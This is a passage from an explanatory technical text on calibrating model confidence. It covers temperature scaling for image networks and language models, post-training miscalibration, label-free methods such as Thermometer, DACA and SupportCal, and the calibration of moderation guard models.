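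With a small Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, the last-layer version matched temperature scaling's log loss of 0.76 and had slightly higher accuracy. Jointly trained temperatures and matrices had a log loss of 0.81, no better than the uncorrected network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the jointly trained ResNet had a log loss of 1.57 and an accuracy of 69%, compared with 1.19 and 74% for temperature scaling. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images and rotated house numbers, the jointly trained ResNet had a lower log loss than temperature scaling but slightly lower accuracy.

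Joint training saves the most effort when one network performs many tasks. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a network to recognise 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces. Temperature scaling would ordinarily require 40 temperatures for this, while joint training of the last layers needed one additional learning rate. The average log loss was 0.21 with joint training, 0.23 without calibration and 0.24 with separate temperatures. Joint training also beat temperature scaling on both accuracy and Brier score for 32 of the 40 attributes.

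## Does post-hoc calibration work for language models?

Most users of a language model cannot retrain it, so a calibration map is often the only correction available to them. Such maps work well when the model chooses from a fixed list of answers, and some need no labelled examples of the task. To calibrate confidence in free-form text, one must first decide which outputs count as the same answer and how to obtain a confidence score.

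### From next-token probabilities to confidence

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. In a multiple-choice question, the answer can be a single token, such as A, B, C or D. Applying the softmax to those four logits alone gives a four-class classifier. If A, B, C and D have next-token probabilities of 57%, 19%, 9.5% and 9.5%, with 5% left for all other tokens, the classifier gives them 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Temperature scaling and the other maps apply to these probabilities as they would to an image network's.

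The same holds for a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. A guard model, for example, checks whether messages to or from a chatbot are harmful, and answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The logits of these two words give the probability

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

Free-form answers have no such list of classes. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different token sequences with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a function B that assigns every output y to a group of equivalent answers. For a question x, group k then has the probability

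$$\pi_k = \sum_{y:\,B(y)=k} p(y \mid x).$$

This sum has far too many terms to compute, so they sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning, in most cases with the help of a second language model. The largest group is the prediction, and its share of the samples is the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%, with a sampling standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

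A method that takes less computation is to prompt the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and use the probability of "yes" as the confidence. Fitting a calibration map to these confidences requires a rule for deciding which answers are correct. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) compares each answer's wording with that of a reference answer, so a correct answer in unusual words can be labeled incorrect.

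Another problem is that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of its final token may not reflect how much its answers vary between runs. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains lead to answer A, and each chain gives its own conclusion a probability of 99%. The final token then has 99% confidence in any single run, although a second run would often reach a different answer. Sampling complete runs and grouping their answers accounts for this variation.

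### The temperature used to generate text

The temperature setting in a chatbot's programming interface uses the same formula as temperature scaling, but users set it by hand, without labelled data, to make text more or less varied. The model applies it to one token at a time. Mattei and Loureiro explain that scaling the probability of the whole text would require a sum over every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

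Scaling each token separately can change which answer is most likely. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, illustrate the problem with a model that chooses between the actions "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door". With slightly altered probabilities, lowering the temperature to 0.5 has the following effect:

| Answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5, each token | T = 0.5, whole answer |
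|---|---|---|---|
| close door | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| tap cabinet | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| tap door | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| another answer | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The word "tap" begins two answers whose probabilities total 0.56, so a lower temperature favours it at the first step. "Close door" loses its lead, even though it was the most likely answer. Shih and colleagues approximate the last column by fine-tuning the model, which changes its weights and so goes beyond post-hoc calibration.

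A higher generation temperature can even make text less random. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that generates two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 after a 1, and with probability 0.01 after a 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the whole sequence from 1.077 to 1.053, because the first token is 0 more often at the higher temperature, and the second token is then almost certain to be 0 too.

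The earlier results, that temperature scaling keeps the predicted class and that raising T never lowers entropy, therefore hold for each next token but not for a whole answer. The generation temperature also changes how often each sampled answer appears, so if those frequencies are used as confidences, the temperature should be the same when fitting a calibration map and when applying it.

### What post-training does to calibration

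Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, usually by minimising log loss. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that post-training made its calibration worse. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, and Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, provide newer measurements. Both used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and computed the ECE with ten bins. The pretrained figures below come from the 2025 paper and the post-trained ones from the 2026 paper:

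| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.5% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 7.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 4.4% | 38.0% |

Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in free-form answers. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size, but many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

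Their explanation starts from log loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its most common answer on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Slightly lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the loss. They prove that top-class calibration over the groups of answers holds exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. Pretraining should find these adjustments if they are easy to learn, which they can be only if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it writes the first token. Post-training often optimises a reward or a preference instead of a proper loss, and the argument then no longer applies.

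The argument also fails when a model reasons at length, because the model usually cannot predict its final answer before it reasons. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was often much lower than its accuracy.

Comparisons between stages of post-training only partly support the theory. In one family of Mistral models, supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers with log loss, left the models fairly well calibrated. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, made their calibration much worse. But Luo, Wang and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters already had an ECE of 14.9% on MedMCQA after supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO raised it to 25.1%, and reinforcement learning with automatically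 checked answers left it almost unchanged at 25.2%. A proper loss such as log loss favours calibration on data like the training examples, and medical exam questions may be too different from them.

### A temperature for a task without labels

One temperature per task can correct much of this overconfidence, but people use language models for many tasks that have no labelled data. Thermometer, the method of Shen and colleagues, predicts the temperature instead:

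1. Collect labelled examples from many other tasks.
2. Train a small network that takes the language model's internal features for a prompt and outputs a temperature. For each task, average these temperatures over the prompts and minimise the log loss at the average, with a penalty against extreme values.
3. For a new task, average the network's outputs over unlabelled prompts and use the result as the task's single temperature.

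Shen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-Chat 7B and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, leaving out each subject in turn. The averages were as follows:

| Temperature | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 1.760 | 0.191 |
| One value fitted to the other 56 subjects | 0.119 | 1.253 | 0.166 |
| Predicted by Thermometer | 0.078 | 1.220 | 0.162 |
| Fitted to the subject's own test labels | 0.062 | 1.205 | 0.161 |

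Thermometer comes close to the last row, which isn't usable in practice because it relies on the test labels. However, the temperature borrowed from other subjects achieves 94% of Thermometer's improvement in log loss. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, the two performed about equally well. A team with labelled data from similar tasks can therefore start with a shared temperature.

Thermometer had a lower ECE than a temperature fitted to fewer than about 30 labelled examples from the new task. A network trained on the 7B model also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions. For free-form answers turned into yes-or-no questions, Thermometer reduced the ECE from 0.127 to 0.065. A shared temperature gave 0.071, and one fitted to the test labels gave 0.029.

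*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for every token, much as input-dependent methods do for images. The method adds one layer, which takes the model's final internal features as input and is fit on general instructions and answers. It uses the usual log loss when the model's most likely token is right, but makes the uniform distribution the target when that token is wrong, because log loss could raise the confidence of some wrong predictions.

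On MMLU, the adaptive method of Xie and colleagues reduced the ECE of Llama-2-Chat 7B from 0.298 to 0.125 and the Brier score from 0.313 to 0.227, with accuracy unchanged at 47.4%. A single temperature reduced the ECE only to 0.270, but they fitted it to the same general text as their own method, where few tokens are part of an answer. Shen and colleagues more than halved the same model's ECE with a single temperature fitted to other exam subjects. The choice of calibration data may therefore explain much of the gap between using one temperature and using many. The gains also varied between models. On trivia questions, the adaptive method lowered the ECE of Qwen-7b-Chat only from 0.272 to 0.254.

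### The pretrained model as an unlabelled reference

Pretrained models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions, so their probabilities can replace labels when fitting the temperature. One runs both versions on unlabelled questions and chooses the temperature for the post-trained model that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities.

Fitting the temperature to match the pretrained model's confidence goes wrong when the pretrained and post-trained versions choose different answers. Suppose the post-trained model chooses A over B with 95% confidence, and the pretrained model gives A only 40%. No temperature can push A below 50%, so the closest match is at an infinite temperature. Enough such questions make the fitted temperature too high and the model underconfident. Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), the method of Luo, Wang and colleagues,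 therefore fits the temperature only to questions where both versions choose the same answer.

Across the MMLU subjects, DACA reduced the average ECE of a post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 9.7%, but each subject had only a small validation set. The reference model can come from another developer. With the pretrained Gemma 3 12B as the reference, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0% and its Brier score from 0.216 to 0.148.

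Discarding every disagreement wastes data. The median disagreement rate was 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. SupportCal, the 2026 method of Luo, Lin and colleagues, keeps these questions but gives them less weight:

$$w = u \times c, \qquad u = \frac{\text{pretrained probability of the chosen answer}}{\text{pretrained model's highest probability}}.$$

Here c is the average of the same ratio over a few other pretrained models. If the pretrained model gives the chosen answer a probability of 30% and the answer it rates most probable 50%, u is 0.6. If c is 0.5, the question counts 0.3 times as much as a question on which the two versions agree.

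The table gives the average ECE on each benchmark. Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its answer, and option reordering averages the predictions over several orders of the answer options.

| Method | MedMCQA, 12 models | MathQA, 7 models |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.9% | 26.4% |
| Stated confidence | 38.3% | 52.2% |
| Option reordering | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| DACA | 6.7% | 7.8% |
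| SupportCal | 5.1% | 5.7% |

SupportCal has the lowest averages, but option reordering beat it on three of the seven MathQA models. The comparison uses only ECE and includes no temperature fitted to labels, so it does not show how much more accurate the probabilities would be with labels. On a sentiment task with three classes, the ECE was still 15.1% after SupportCal, compared with 16.6% after DACA. Part of the remaining error may come from the reference model, since its errors would carry over if it were poorly calibrated on the task.

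Two other 2026 papers go beyond adjusting the final probabilities. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* also accounts for how post-training changed the model's intermediate layers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* adapts the model and its calibration parameters together, an approach similar to the joint training of image networks.

### Moderation classifiers

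A guard model's confidence can determine whether it blocks a message or sends it to a person for review. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Even the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for user messages and 11.4% for chatbot responses. Several models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

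Calibration was worse on jailbreaks, which are user messages designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. On these, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful messages that are flagged with the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and a score of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most about 13%. An ECE so far above the error rate must come mostly from underconfidence, as with the EVA-02 image model. A temperature fitted to ordinary messages, where the model is overconfident, would make the underconfidence worse.

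Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling more helpful for chatbot responses and contextual calibration more helpful for user messages. Contextual calibration uses an input without content to estimate a model's bias towards one label, then removes that bias. It needs no labelled data, but unlike temperature scaling, it can change predictions.

Recent guard models vary widely in calibration. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.103 on the WildGuardMix benchmark for GPT-6-Luna, a general-purpose model. The specialised Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 0.085, and the best model had 0.034. The results also show the limits of ECE. Supervised adaptation of a model called Kev hardly changed its ECE, from 0.121 to 0.119, but cut its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.123 because the adapted model was much better at separating harmful from harmless messages.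 *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also finds that some of the strongest guard classifiers have unreliable confidence estimates.

A single temperature can be enough to calibrate a guard that outputs only a label. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), temperature scaling reduced such a guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. A guard that reasoned before giving its label was much harder to adjust, because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one and temperature scaling cannot rank messages that have the same score. When the threshold allowed only 1% of harmless messages to trigger an alarm, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches.

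Confidence thresholds may also fail to transfer to new data. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guard model whose developers set a threshold so that it would decide at least 80% of cases itself. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, the model decided only 34% to 42%. Adding a calibration loss during training made the threshold more stable. Without such training, a team would have to check the threshold on messages from each new setting.

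### When the provider hides the probabilities

Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which is often enough for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. If an interface returns only text, the user can ask the same question several times and count how often each answer appears. Small samples make this count noisy. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time, the standard error of the measured share is 14 percentage points with ten samples and 6.5 with 50, and 50 samples cost about 50 times as much as one.

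Small samples also produce false certainty. If all ten sampled answers agree, the confidence is 100%, which temperature scaling cannot lower. Adding one imaginary sample for "any other answer" reduces the confidence to 10/11, or 91%, which temperature scaling can then adjust.

Asking the model to state its confidence takes only one call, but in the SupportCal experiments the stated confidences were worse calibrated than the uncorrected probabilities. Averaging five stated confidences reduced the ECE on MedMCQA from 38.3% to 29.7%, which is still far too high to use them without correction.

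The sampled share and the stated confidence can be useful even if neither is a good probability. With a few hundred labelled questions, one can record whether each answer was right and use Platt scaling to predict that outcome from either number, as in the top-versus-all method. A logistic regression can also use both at once.
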